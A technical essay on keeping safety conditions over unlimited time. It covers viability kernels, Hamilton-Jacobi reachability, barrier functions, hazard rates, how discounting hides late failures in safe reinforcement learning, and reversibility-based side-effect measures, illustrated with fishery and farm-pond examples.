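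In the first round, the algorithm removes the stock of 1, because even the smallest catch leaves nothing. It keeps the stock of 2, because a catch of 1 leaves a stock of 1, which was in the set when the round began. In the second round, it removes the stock of 2, because the stock of 1 is no longer in the set. A stock of 3 regrows to 4 and falls back to 3 after a catch of 1, so the third round removes nothing and the kernel contains only the stock of 3.

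A stock of 2 is therefore safe today and passes a check that looks one step ahead, but the fishers are certain to break a requirement within two years. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) makes the general point that an agent may be in a state where it can avoid immediate failure but will still fail later. The states left after k rounds are those from which the agent can last at least k more steps. Once a round removes nothing, every remaining state has an action that leads to a remaining state, so the agent can continue for ever.

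An agent that starts in the kernel can still leave it by choosing the wrong action. If the fishers take 2 tonnes from a stock of 3, they end the year with the doomed stock of 2. A constraint based on the kernel therefore has to allow only actions that keep the agent inside it.

In some fisheries, looking one year ahead is enough to tell whether safety can last. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues prove this for a two-species model, which they apply to hake and anchovy off Peru. Their main condition is that neither stock shrinks when both are at their minimum and the fishers take only the minimum catch. A state is then in the kernel if both stocks are acceptable now and would still be acceptable after a year of minimum catches. From such a state, the fishers could bring each stock to exactly its minimum every year while catching at least the minimum. The bay fails the main condition because a catch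 of 1 wipes out the minimum stock of 1.

### Harm at any delay

The same algorithm rules out burying the drum of pesticide, however long it takes to leak. Let the state include the number of years until the leak, and let the safe set be every state with a clean pond. The first round removes the state with one year to go, since every action from there leads to a polluted pond. The second round removes the state with two years to go, and round D removes the state just after the farmer buries a drum that will leak in D years. Burying the drum then leads out of the remaining set, which the constraint forbids.

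The algorithm needs more rounds when the harm is further away, but it reaches the same answer. It either removes a state or keeps it, without discounting later harm.

All this requires the state to include whatever carries the harm forward. In the phosphorus example with a slow inflow, the state must include the inflow q as well as the stock. The kernel is then the terminal set found earlier, in which the stock plus 125q² is at most 1,000. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) likewise recommends including a boat's speed in the state when its rowers can change that speed only gradually.

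### A store that the model leaves out

Now suppose that nobody has thought about the mud. The farmer's model has only two states, clear and green. In the farm's records for the past century, clear water stayed clear under the usual amount of fertiliser, so it does in the model too. The algorithm therefore puts "clear" in the kernel and allows the usual amount for ever. The water turns green in year 1,001. More rounds of the algorithm would not have helped, because year 1 and year 1,000 are the same state in the model. If the state had included the phosphorus in the mud, the algorithm would have forbidden the addition that took the phosphorus past 1,000.

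*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports a similar failure in a real robot. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72 °C. The filter relied on a model learned from camera images. With both a colour camera and a thermal camera, it lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, but with the colour camera alone it failed 85% of the time.

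An ordinary accuracy test might have missed the problem. A simple classifier using the colour images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot, but only 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. Guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues also found that training a filter with thermal images makes it safer, though more cautious, even if it later has only the colour camera. But someone has to know that temperature matters before adding a thermal camera.

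A filter that can't tell a safe state from an unsafe one has to treat them alike. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar situations and calculate the share of safe actions that fall into a group with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per group must reject at least that share of safe actions to avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data. A farmer who knows about the mud but can't measure it has the same problem. The water can be clear with any stock up to 1,000, so the only rule certain to be safe is to add nothing.

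### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The position of a car or the weight of a fish stock can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't check every state. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes the usual solution, which is to run the algorithm on a grid of points. The result approaches the true kernel as the grid gets finer. But *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that at any given spacing, the computed kernel may include unsafe states.

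Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the choice between keeping and removing a state with a number. The designer first defines a margin l(x), which is negative when state x is outside the safe set. *When World Models Lie* (2026) defines the value of a state as the lowest margin the system will ever have if the agent follows the safest policy:

V(x) = max over policies of the minimum of l over all future times.

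A negative value means that the system will fail whatever the agent does. The value satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state. For the bay, let the margin be the stock minus 1, and suppose that an empty bay stays empty. The calculation starts with V equal to the margin and applies the equation repeatedly.

| Stock | Margin | V after round 1 | V after round 2 |
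|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The values for stocks of 1 and 2 turn negative in the same rounds that the first algorithm removed those states. There is no discount factor, so a future shortfall of 1 tonne gives a value of −1 whether it comes next year or in 10,000 years.

The starting point matters because the equation has more than one solution. In the bay, the equation also holds if V(3) is any number between −1 and 2, since a stock of 3 can lead back to itself. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) explains that the standard calculation reaches the kernel if it starts by overestimating which states are safe. Methods that learn V from experience usually add a discount factor to make the solution unique, which brings back some of the problems of discounting.

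The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the cost of grid methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that in practice engineers have used them with at most six. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables already require a trillion points. Adding the phosphorus in the mud would multiply that by 100, so the extra variables needed to capture late harm soon make an exact calculation impossible. Neural networks have handled more than 100 variables, but someone then has to check that the learned values are right. (If disturbances can also push the system, engineers compute a smaller set, the discriminating kernel, which allows for every possible disturbance.)

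### Control barrier functions

A designer may not need the whole kernel. A control barrier function h is zero or positive on a chosen part of the safe set and negative everywhere else. At each step the agent may take only actions for which

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the agent never leaves the chosen part. In continuous time, the condition limits how fast h may fall. The factor 1 − α resembles a discount factor, but it controls how quickly the agent may use up its margin and gives late harm no smaller weight.

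If the farmer can change the inflow at will, h could be 1,000 minus the stock. With α = 0.001, the farmer may add at most 0.1% of the remaining room each year, the same schedule that kept the cumulative budget from running out. If the inflow can fall by only 0.004 a year, this function no longer works. At a stock of 999 and an inflow of 1, the rule allows an addition of 0.001, but the farmer can't cut the inflow below 0.996. The designer needs a function that always leaves the agent at least one allowed action, such as 1,000 minus the stock minus 125q². The states where such a function is zero or positive form a viability domain, so they lie in the kernel, but they may be only a small part of it.

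A Hamilton-Jacobi filter usually leaves the agent's actions unchanged until the value nears zero, then switches to the safest action. A barrier filter corrects the agent's actions more smoothly. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) say that engineers can in principle turn a Hamilton-Jacobi value into a barrier function, but they find that the values current methods learn from images are unsuitable. One reason is that the training data come only from the safest policy, so the values are inaccurate for the ordinary actions that a barrier filter has to evaluate.

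### Empty kernels and time in violation

If the fishers in the bay need a catch of 2 instead of 1, the kernel is empty. A stock of 3 falls to 2 and then to 0, so no policy can meet both requirements for ever. An instruction to stay in the kernel is then useless, but the calculation still reveals the conflict before the fish are gone. Heitzig and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with looser limits, or looking for the policy that does the least damage. *Sustainability, optimality, and viability in the Ramsey model* examines what makes the kernel empty in a standard model of economic growth, where people need a minimum level of consumption and positive wealth. Technological progress makes these requirements easier to meet for ever, while population growth makes them harder to meet.

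Even if a kernel exists, the system may already be outside it. Stocks of 2 and 0 both lie outside, and the kernel alone doesn't show which is worse or what to do next. De Lara, Martinet and Doyen, in *Risque et durabilité*, use the minimal time of crisis, which is the smallest possible number of periods in which at least one requirement fails. It is zero exactly when the starting state is in the kernel.

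Suppose the fishers can add 1 tonne from a hatchery in any year in which they catch nothing. From a stock of 2, they miss the minimum catch for one year and then have a stock of 3, so the minimal time of crisis is 1. It is 2 from a stock of 1, and 3 from an empty bay. The best plan from a stock of 2 is to restock at once, because fishing for another year would add a year of crisis later. But the measure doesn't reflect how bad each year is, so a year with a catch just below the minimum counts the same as a year with an empty bay. Without the hatchery, the minimal time of crisis is infinite for every stock below 3, because the fishers can never get back to 3.

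De Lara and colleagues use this measure to present viability as a "degenerate" form of optimisation that aims to minimise the number of failures, and in which many policies may tie for best. In constrained MDP terms, each period of violation has a cost of 1 and the limit on the total is zero. The kernel contains exactly the states from which some policy meets that limit. Like a zero limit on a discounted total, this limit forbids violations however far in the future they occur.

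### Ranking paths and choosing thresholds

Economists object that viability doesn't rank the paths that meet the requirements, so a path that barely meets them counts the same as one that makes everyone rich. De Lara and colleagues reply that a planner can apply a second criterion to the viable paths, which is how a constrained MDP works. But the second criterion may push the system close to the limit. In the growth model, the path with the best consumption over time runs along the boundary of the kernel of a related system. On a boundary, a small error in the model can take the system outside.

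The kernel also depends on thresholds that someone has to choose, and calculating it shows which of them matter. With a minimum catch of 0, the bay's kernel contains stocks of 1, 2 and 3. With a minimum of 1, it contains only the stock of 3, and with a minimum of 2 it is empty. A minimum catch of 0 is the least protective, because it allows the fishers to take 3 tonnes from a full bay and leave a stock of 1, which never regrows. They can then comply for ever, but only by never fishing again. When the minimum catch is 1, raising the minimum stock from 1 to 2 or 3 doesn't change the kernel, because a stock of 3 was already the only one that could last.

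De Lara and colleagues accept that thresholds contain the value judgements that economists usually put into a utility function. They suggest working out how much one threshold must fall for another to rise, so that people can choose between the combinations. They also suggest softening the thresholds, for example by giving partial credit for falling slightly short, which would make the thresholds work more like penalties than limits.

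### Safety with and without management

A stock of 3 can last for ever only if the fishers limit their catch every year. Other systems stay safe when nobody does anything. The viability kernel includes both, and Heitzig and colleagues separate them. They distinguish a system's default behaviour from what people can make it do through management, and they divide the kernel into four regions:

- In a shelter, the system stays in the desirable region without any management.
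- In a glade, it would eventually drift out of the desirable region if left alone, but management can bring it to a shelter without leaving that region.
- In a lake, management can keep it in the desirable region for ever, but the only way to a shelter leads through undesirable states.
- In a backwater, management can also keep it in the desirable region for ever, but there is no way to a shelter at all.

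One of their examples is a fairground ride that swings like a pendulum. An engine can push it in one direction, and the riders get sick if it moves faster than 0.5 in the model's units. Hanging at rest is a shelter. The engine can hold the ride at an angle of about 37°, which the riders enjoy more, but this position is in a glade. If the engine fails there, the ride swings down and reaches a speed of about 0.63. The steepest angle from which it can swing freely without making anyone sick is about 29°. The operator therefore has to choose whether to rely on the engine for a more exciting ride. Balancing the ride almost upright is even more exciting, but that position is in a lake, because the ride can't come down to rest from there without exceeding 0.5.

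People face a similar choice when they consider leaving a shelter for somewhere that offers more. Heitzig and colleagues describe two safe regions, one better than the other, separated by a stretch where the system stays safe only under management. Their example is new technologies with unknown side effects. Staying put avoids the risk of a breakdown on the way but gives up the better region.

In climate policy, they compare cutting emissions with reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Cutting emissions moves the planet towards a shelter, though it may cost more in the short term. Reflecting sunlight may bring the planet to a glade or a lake, where warming would be very rapid if a crisis or technical failure stopped the reflection. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) separates lakes where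 people can forever postpone choosing whether to head for the shelter from those where the way there eventually closes.

Heitzig and colleagues worked out these regions for simple models, mostly with two variables, and don't claim to have mapped the real climate. Kittel and colleagues adapted an algorithm from viability theory to find the regions automatically, and used it on a three-variable model of atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. These maps don't show whether a glade is worth the risk, which depends partly on how likely the management is to fail.

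## Keeping a condition for ever when chance and learning enter

A safe state that depends on management lasts only as long as the management does. Suppose an earth bank keeps a slurry pit from draining into the farmer's pond, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that a storm breaks the bank and ruins the pond for good. This 0.1% is the hazard, the probability that an irreversible loss happens in a given step if it has not happened yet. The pond survives T years with probability 0.999ᵀ, which is 90% after 105 years, 50% after 693 years and 0.005% after 10,000 years. It lasts about 1,000 years on average, but the probability that it lasts for ever is zero. With a hazard of one in a million a year, the pond would have a 50% chance of surviving 693,000 years, but any constant hazard above zero makes its eventual loss certain.

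The pond has a chance of lasting for ever only if the hazard falls fast enough. When the hazards in different years are independent and none of them is 100%, the chance of surviving them all is positive exactly when their sum is finite. If the farmer strengthens the bank every year so that the hazard in year t is 1/(t+1)² (25%, 11%, 6% and so on), the hazards add up to about 0.64 and the pond lasts for ever with probability one half. If the hazard is 1/(t+1) instead, it still falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit. The chance of surviving T years is then 1/(T+1), which falls towards zero as T grows.

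Two inequalities explain the rule. If the hazards so far add up to H, the chance of surviving them is at most e⁻ᴴ, which goes to zero as H grows without limit. The chance of failing after a given year is at most the sum of the remaining hazards, which is small from some year onwards if the total is finite. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* used the second inequality by giving each step a smaller risk allowance than the one before.

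### When safety for ever has a positive chance

Most models have fixed rules, so the hazard in a given state doesn't fall just because time passes. For such systems Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a strict condition. The next state depends on the present state and a random disturbance, such as rainfall, and any policy is already part of the system. Wu and colleagues make three assumptions:

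- The safe set X is closed and bounded.
- The next state changes continuously with the present state and the disturbance.
- The disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution at every step. They lie in a closed and bounded range, and every part of that range, however small, has a positive probability.

Under these assumptions, some state in X has a positive chance of staying in X for ever if and only if X contains a robust invariant set. This is a non-empty set of states that the system never leaves, whatever disturbances occur. Wu and colleagues credit the underlying lemma to 2014 work by Tkachev and Abate and give their own proof.

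Let V(x) be the probability of staying in X for ever from state x. The assumptions ensure that V reaches a highest value, m, somewhere in X. The states where V equals m are the safest. V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states, so from one of the safest states that average is m. No next state can have a value above m to offset one below it, so the next state is also one of the safest, with probability 1. The same holds at every later step. A system that starts in one of the safest states therefore never leaves X, so m must be 1.

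This does not rule out a disturbance with probability zero that pushes the system out. But if one disturbance did so, then by continuity slightly different ones would too. Together they would have positive probability, which contradicts the result just proved.

The strengthened bank gives the pond a 50% chance of lasting for ever, although every year brings some risk. This isn't a counterexample, because the proof needs a state with the highest chance of lasting for ever, and here there isn't one. The hazard depends on the year, so the state has to include the year, and the years have no upper bound. The chance of lasting for ever is 1/2 from year 1, 2/3 from year 2 and 3/4 from year 3, and it keeps rising without reaching a maximum.

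For a rule such as "always keep X", the theorem means that if X contains no robust invariant set, where safety is certain, the probability of keeping X for ever is zero from every starting state. Even the rule "keep X for ever with a probability of at least 1%" then rules out every starting state, so the designer has to change the policy, widen X or settle for a limited period. The farmer can do better by emptying the slurry pit, after which no storm can ruin the pond this way. If emptying it takes five years, the pond lasts for ever with a probability of 99.5%.

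The answer also depends on the worst disturbance the designer considers possible. A bank may hold for ever if no storm brings more than 300 mm of rain, but be certain to fail eventually if 400 mm is possible, however rare. Engineers often model disturbances with a bell curve, which has no upper limit. If such disturbances can push the state any distance, the system is certain to leave every bounded set eventually.

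Wu and colleagues turn their theorem into a method for systems whose dynamics are known but whose disturbances have an unknown distribution. They first compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the range of disturbances. They then use samples of the disturbance to find other states from which the system is likely to reach that set within K steps without leaving X. If each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, the chance of staying safe for ever is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. K counts only the steps before the system reaches the set, so the bound doesn't shrink afterwards.

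In one simulated example with ε = 0.03, the largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the safe set, while the method certified about 87% of the safe set with 99.9% confidence. The guaranteed probability of staying safe falls from 97% for states that reach the invariant set in one step to 63% for those that need fifteen. From one particular state, it is 94% for all time. An earlier method certified nearly the whole safe set, but its guarantee is 97% per step, which compounds to 5% over 100 steps.

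### How long humanity can expect to last

Philosophers disagree over whether the risk of human extinction is constant over time. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance that the next hundred years will bring an existential catastrophe, by which he means extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would survive five more centuries on average.

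David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that such a constant risk limits how much we gain by reducing the risk in this century alone. If the risk per century is r, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds exactly f centuries to that number, whatever r is. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century, because the same risk returns in the next. So if every century is equally valuable, people who believe the risk is high and constant can't also claim that reducing it now is astronomically valuable.

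Ord believes the high risk will pass. Humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases, and he estimates the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century. Most of the present risk comes from recent human inventions, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He argues that humanity can't survive many centuries at this level, so it will either bring the risk under control or succumb to it. The next table shows how much this matters, assuming a present risk of one in six and treating any catastrophe as the end.

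| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Centuries gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 for ever | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 6 for 3 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 5,789 | 116 |
| 1 in 6 for 20 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 266 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 6 for 3 centuries, then 1 in 100 | 59 | 1.2 |

Thorstad accepts that a passing period of danger would change the conclusion. But he replies that the risk would have to fall soon and very far, as the last two rows illustrate, and that nobody has given good reasons to expect this. He considers growing wisdom, economic growth that pays for more safety, and settlements on other planets, and finds each too weak. The long record of survival doesn't settle the matter either, since it is good evidence that natural risks are low but little evidence about the risks from new technologies.

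A defender of Ord's view doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall. If the second row has a 10% chance of being right and the first row a 90% chance, cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds about 12 centuries on average, over a hundred times as many as under constant risk. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how probable a large and lasting fall is, and there is no earlier case from which to estimate that probability. Neither side's argument requires humanity to last for ever. Even a constant risk of one in 10,000 makes a catastrophe certain after a long enough time, though that time would be very long.

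### Why learning brings discounting back

The farmer knew the bank's hazard, but a learning agent has to find out from experience which states allow it to stay safe for ever. The Hamilton-Jacobi value, the lowest safety margin still to come under the safest policy, gives late failures full weight. But its equation has more than one solution, so a learner can settle on a wrong value and never correct it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* that the undiscounted value can also jump between neighbouring states. A neural network that produces smooth estimates will blur such a jump, which may mark the boundary between states that can be kept safe and states where failure is unavoidable.

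In 2019 Jaime Fisac and co-authors introduced a discount factor to make the value learnable. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Fisac also co-wrote, build on this equation. In a predictable world it reads

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over actions of V(x′) }.

Here l(x) is again the current margin and x′ is the next state. As with a cost critic, discounting shrinks the largest error in every round of updates, so there is only one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. If we read γ as describing a process that ends at random, this solution is the expected worst margin before the process ends. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value.

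At any fixed γ below 1, however, the boundary of the safe set moves. Suppose the margin is 1 now and stays at 1 until step k, when it falls to −1 whatever the agent does. The undiscounted value is −1 for every k. In the discounted equation, the state at step k has a value of −1 and the state one step earlier has a value of (1 − γ) − γ, or 1 − 2γ. Working back to the present gives

V = 1 − 2γᵏ.

This is positive whenever γᵏ is below one half. At γ = 0.99, any state that is doomed to fail 69 or more steps later therefore counts as safe. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is 693 steps, as in the bank example, because the random ending then has the same 0.1% chance per step as the storm. If the farmer buries a drum of pesticide that will leak in 70 years, a filter that relies on the sign of V at γ = 0.99 raises no alarm until the leak is 68 years away, two years after the drum was buried.

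How the margin is measured also matters. If the margin is 1,000 now and −1 at the next step, the discounted value is 1,000 × 0.01 − 0.99, or about 9, so a state one step from certain failure looks safe. If the margin stays at 1 until it drops to −99 at the failure, the state looks doomed up to 458 steps ahead. Designers can therefore detect failures earlier by assigning them very negative margins, but with any finite margin, a doomed state far enough from failure still looks safe. The error is always towards making states look too safe, because the worst margin before a random ending can't be lower than the worst margin of all time.

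The same thing happens when the agent learns a probability instead of a margin. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) want an agent to estimate its chance of never entering an unsafe state, including when it isn't sure which of several tasks it faces. The exact equation for this chance has the same convergence problem, so they train on a discounted version, which they prove is the chance of no violation before a random ending. For the pond behind its bank, with a hazard of 0.1% and γ = 0.99, the discounted chance is 91%, although the chance of lasting for ever is zero.

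### Three repairs from 2026

One repair is to discount the margin at each future time and then take the lowest result, as El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) do in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. In discrete steps, the value of a state under a fixed policy is the lowest γᵗl(xₜ) over all future times t. Discounting shrinks the margin of a late failure towards zero but never changes its sign. In the example with the margin of 1 and the failure at step k, the value is −γᵏ, which is negative for every k.

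El-Hajj and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a unique solution, and that this solution is the discounted value that the Hamilton-Jacobi equation describes. They develop the argument for reaching a target in a system without random disturbances, and say that it also applies to avoiding a target. Their numerical results agreed closely with standard Hamilton-Jacobi solutions, including on where the boundary lies.

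Even when the value has the correct sign, that sign can be hard to determine. Over unlimited time, a state that stays safe for ever has a value of exactly 0, because discounting shrinks even a large margin towards 0 in the distant future. A doomed state therefore has to be identified by a value below 0. For a failure 1,000 steps away at γ = 0.99, the value is −0.00004, and a learned estimate would have to be accurate enough to distinguish this from 0. The value also doesn't show how large a safe state's margin is.

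Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, change how many steps each update covers. The usual method compares the current margin with the estimate for the next state, so each update carries information about a failure back only one step. Chen and colleagues instead draw a random number of steps n, which averages 1/(1−λ), and take the worst margin the robot recorded over those steps. With probability δⁿ, they also compare that margin with the current estimate for the state reached after n steps. They prove that the updates converge whenever δ is below 1, and that the result approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1. A designer can therefore raise λ for accuracy without changing δ, whereas in Fisac's equation moving γ towards 1 makes the value more accurate but weakens convergence.

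For any fixed λ below 1, the method still classifies some doomed states as safe. In the same example, with the paper's settings of 0.99 for both λ and δ and no cap on n, the value is 1 − 2 × 0.99ᵏ(1 + 0.01k), which turns positive at 167 steps instead of 69.

The tests used a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance or avoid thrown balls. In simulation on flat ground, the method gave nearly 100% of the possible warning time before a fall, compared with 22% for the discounted one-step method. It wrongly classified 0.2% of doomed states as safe, compared with 49% for the discounted method. On the real robot, it gave 81% of the possible warning time when people pushed the robot, compared with 62% for the discounted method, and 74% when they threw balls at it, compared with 14%.

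Discounting probably explains little of this gap. When Chen and colleagues set λ to zero, which amounts to one-step updates without Fisac's discount, the simulated results were almost as bad as the baseline's. The slow spread of information seems to have been the main problem. Looking further ahead didn't always help. When people pushed the real robot, looking two steps ahead on average gave slightly more warning than looking an average of a hundred steps ahead, perhaps because noisy sensors make distant predictions unreliable. The method learns from recordings of limited length, so its data leave out any failure that comes after a recording ends.

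The remaining repair asks whether the agent can safely reach a place where safety is certain, rather than whether its current state will stay safe for ever. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* starts from a small base set of states, within which a simple controller provably keeps the system for ever. A backup policy then receives a reward of βᴺ for reaching this set safely in N steps, where β is a discount factor, and 0 if it fails or never arrives. Discounting here only favours a quicker return. A state from which failure is inevitable scores 0 however distant the failure is, because it can't lead to the base set.

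The method now errs on the side of caution. It would treat a boat as unsafe if the boat could circle safely for ever but never reach harbour. Learning may also miss safe routes that take many steps, because βᴺ becomes tiny for long journeys.

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the learned values being right. As in model predictive shielding, the system allows only actions after which it can still return safely. If the dynamics are known and deterministic, and the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can return, it stays safe at every later step. In tests on a simulated vehicle and quadrotor, all 10,000 episodes of each task were safe. Without the layer that restricts its actions, the quadrotor's trained policy was never safe. Learning improved performance by finding more ways to return. Near the quadrotor's height limit, the learned backup policy could recover from 69%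 of the states tested, compared with 36% for a hand-designed one.

### What a finite number of samples can establish

Better updates can't remove the difficulty entirely. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022), Yang, Littman and Carbin study conditions written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay in X" or "eventually reach Y". They prove that a learning algorithm can't guarantee, after a known number of samples, that its policy is probably close to the best one unless some fixed number of steps always settles whether the condition holds. "Stay in X for the next 100 steps" meets this requirement, but "always stay in X" and most other objectives over unlimited time don't.

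A choice between two banks shows why. One bank can never break, and the other breaks with probability p each year, but the farmer doesn't know which is which. The pond lasts for ever with probability 1 behind the first bank and 0 behind the second, so a wrong choice is as bad as it could be. If p is one in a million, 1,000 years of simulated weather will almost certainly show no break in either bank. A long enough simulation would reveal this p, but for any length the farmer fixes in advance, a small enough p would go undetected.

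Discounting makes the problem learnable by making the difference between the banks matter less. At γ = 0.99, the weaker bank has a 99.99% chance of holding until the random ending, so by that measure it is almost as good as the stronger one.

Extra knowledge can remove the obstacle without discounting. Suppose the farmer knows that any bank that can break has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so each year. About 3,000 simulated years without a break are then enough to rule out the weaker bank with 95% confidence. If the smallest possible chance is one in a million, it takes about three million simulated years. An agent that knows which transitions are possible can also work out which sets of states it can be certain of staying in. It still has to estimate its chance of reaching them, which may require a limit on how long that takes.

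Wu and colleagues rely on knowledge of this kind. Because they know the dynamics and the full range of disturbances, they can compute the robust invariant set without samples. They need samples only for the steps that lead to it. With 3% risk per step, 99.9% confidence and a certificate function with 15 coefficients, their formula requires about 1,500 samples. But if the true range includes a storm larger than any they allowed for, the set may not be invariant, and 1,500 samples without such a storm would not reveal the mistake.

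## Reversibility and reachability as constraints

Whoever draws up a safe set must decide in advance which states are acceptable. A rule that every act must be reversible seems to require much less advance judgment about which consequences matter. If the farmer can always move a fence back, nobody has to know beforehand whether moving it will harm the hedgehogs, because the farmer can correct the mistake once someone notices it.

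Researchers have formalized this idea in four main ways. A rule can require the agent to preserve a way back to its starting state, access to other states, its ability to pursue other goals, or its ability to do tasks that someone may set later. In every version, the designer must also decide how long going back may take, usually by choosing a discount factor.

### A way back to the start

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) addresses how a robot can explore unknown ground without getting stuck. A policy is δ-safe if a robot recalled at any moment can still get home with probability at least δ. Beginners flying model helicopters follow a similar rule when they stay low enough to land safely by cutting the engine.

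In the usual version, the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to enter a trap at step 230 still counts as 90% safe, because the recall has a 90% chance of coming first. This is the same delay at which a discounted limit of 0.1 began to allow the farmer's drum of pesticide. The designer can fix the date of the recall instead, but then traps that the robot enters after that date don't count. In both versions, the robot may take any number of steps to return home.

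Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden states and actions can't replace their rule. Suppose a rover has a 10% chance of overturning each time it drives over a certain rock, and must keep at least an 80% chance of getting home. It may drive over the rock twice, which leaves an 81% chance, but not three times. A list can't set this limit, because it must either forbid driving over the rock or allow it any number of times.

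"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" requires a single return plan with a high enough chance of success, given everything the robot considers possible. If one of two roads leads home and the other into a pit, a way home exists, but a rover that can't tell the roads apart has only a 50% chance of taking it. Deciding whether there is any δ-safe policy, meaning one that keeps the probability of being able to return at or above δ, is NP-hard in general. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check but may rule out some safe policies.

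An exploring robot needs to check both that the ground ahead is safe and that it can get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares several methods on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater and a hill. A rover that avoided dangerous ground but ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked only the way back got no warning of dangerous ground, because its model treated every place as reachable. A method that checked both explored over 80% of the area safely within reach.

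*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a robot to undo its own work. One policy attempts the task, and a second, the reset policy, returns the robot close to its starting position. Before each action by the first policy, the robot estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. In a simulated pushing task, the robot eventually did as well as with ordinary training and needed half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as with ordinary training.

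The reward for resetting determines what counts as going back. In the running tasks, this reward is high when the robot stands upright. A robot that tramples a flower bed and then stands up again would count as reset.

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a robot asks a person which states it can't recover from. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the point of no return by repeatedly halving the record of the robot's steps. For a record of 10,000 steps, 14 questions are enough. When a simulated robot handled objects, the method needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. But the person has to know what the robot can undo, which is easier to judge for an object on the floor than for a change to a pond.

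### How much a slow recovery counts

Later methods measure reachability on a scale from 0 to 1. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. If it never arrives, γᴺ counts as zero.

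With γ = 0.99, a repair that takes 100 steps counts as 37% reachable, nearly the same score as a repair that has a 37% chance of working almost immediately and otherwise fails permanently. With γ = 1, the formula gives the probability of ever reaching the target state, so a forest that needs 10,000 years to regrow counts as fully recoverable. The same forest counts as practically unrecoverable with γ = 0.99 and yearly steps.

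Discounting reachability makes a slow recovery look like a permanent loss, so a lower discount factor γ is stricter about damage that takes long to repair. Discounting a cost has the opposite effect, because it makes late harm look small. No value of γ makes the reachability measure count what happens during the recovery, such as animals having nowhere to live for 10,000 years. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the measure also counts a state one step away as close, even if that step carries a large cost.

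The formula also uses the best policy for getting back, whether or not anyone follows it. An agent that turns the pond green keeps a high score if it could clear the pond within a year, even if it never does.

### Measuring how much is lost

A strict rule to keep the starting state reachable would prevent a cook from making an omelette, because a broken egg can't be restored. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times a measure of how far the current state is from a baseline state, which represents how things would otherwise be.

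The simplest measure is one minus the reachability of the baseline state. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, this measure is at its maximum, so further damage does not increase it. For example, an agent that has to break an egg would have no reason under this measure to avoid also setting the kitchen on fire.

Relative reachability is sensitive to the amount of damage. It looks at every state x and averages the losses:

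d(s; b) = average over all states x of max{R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0},

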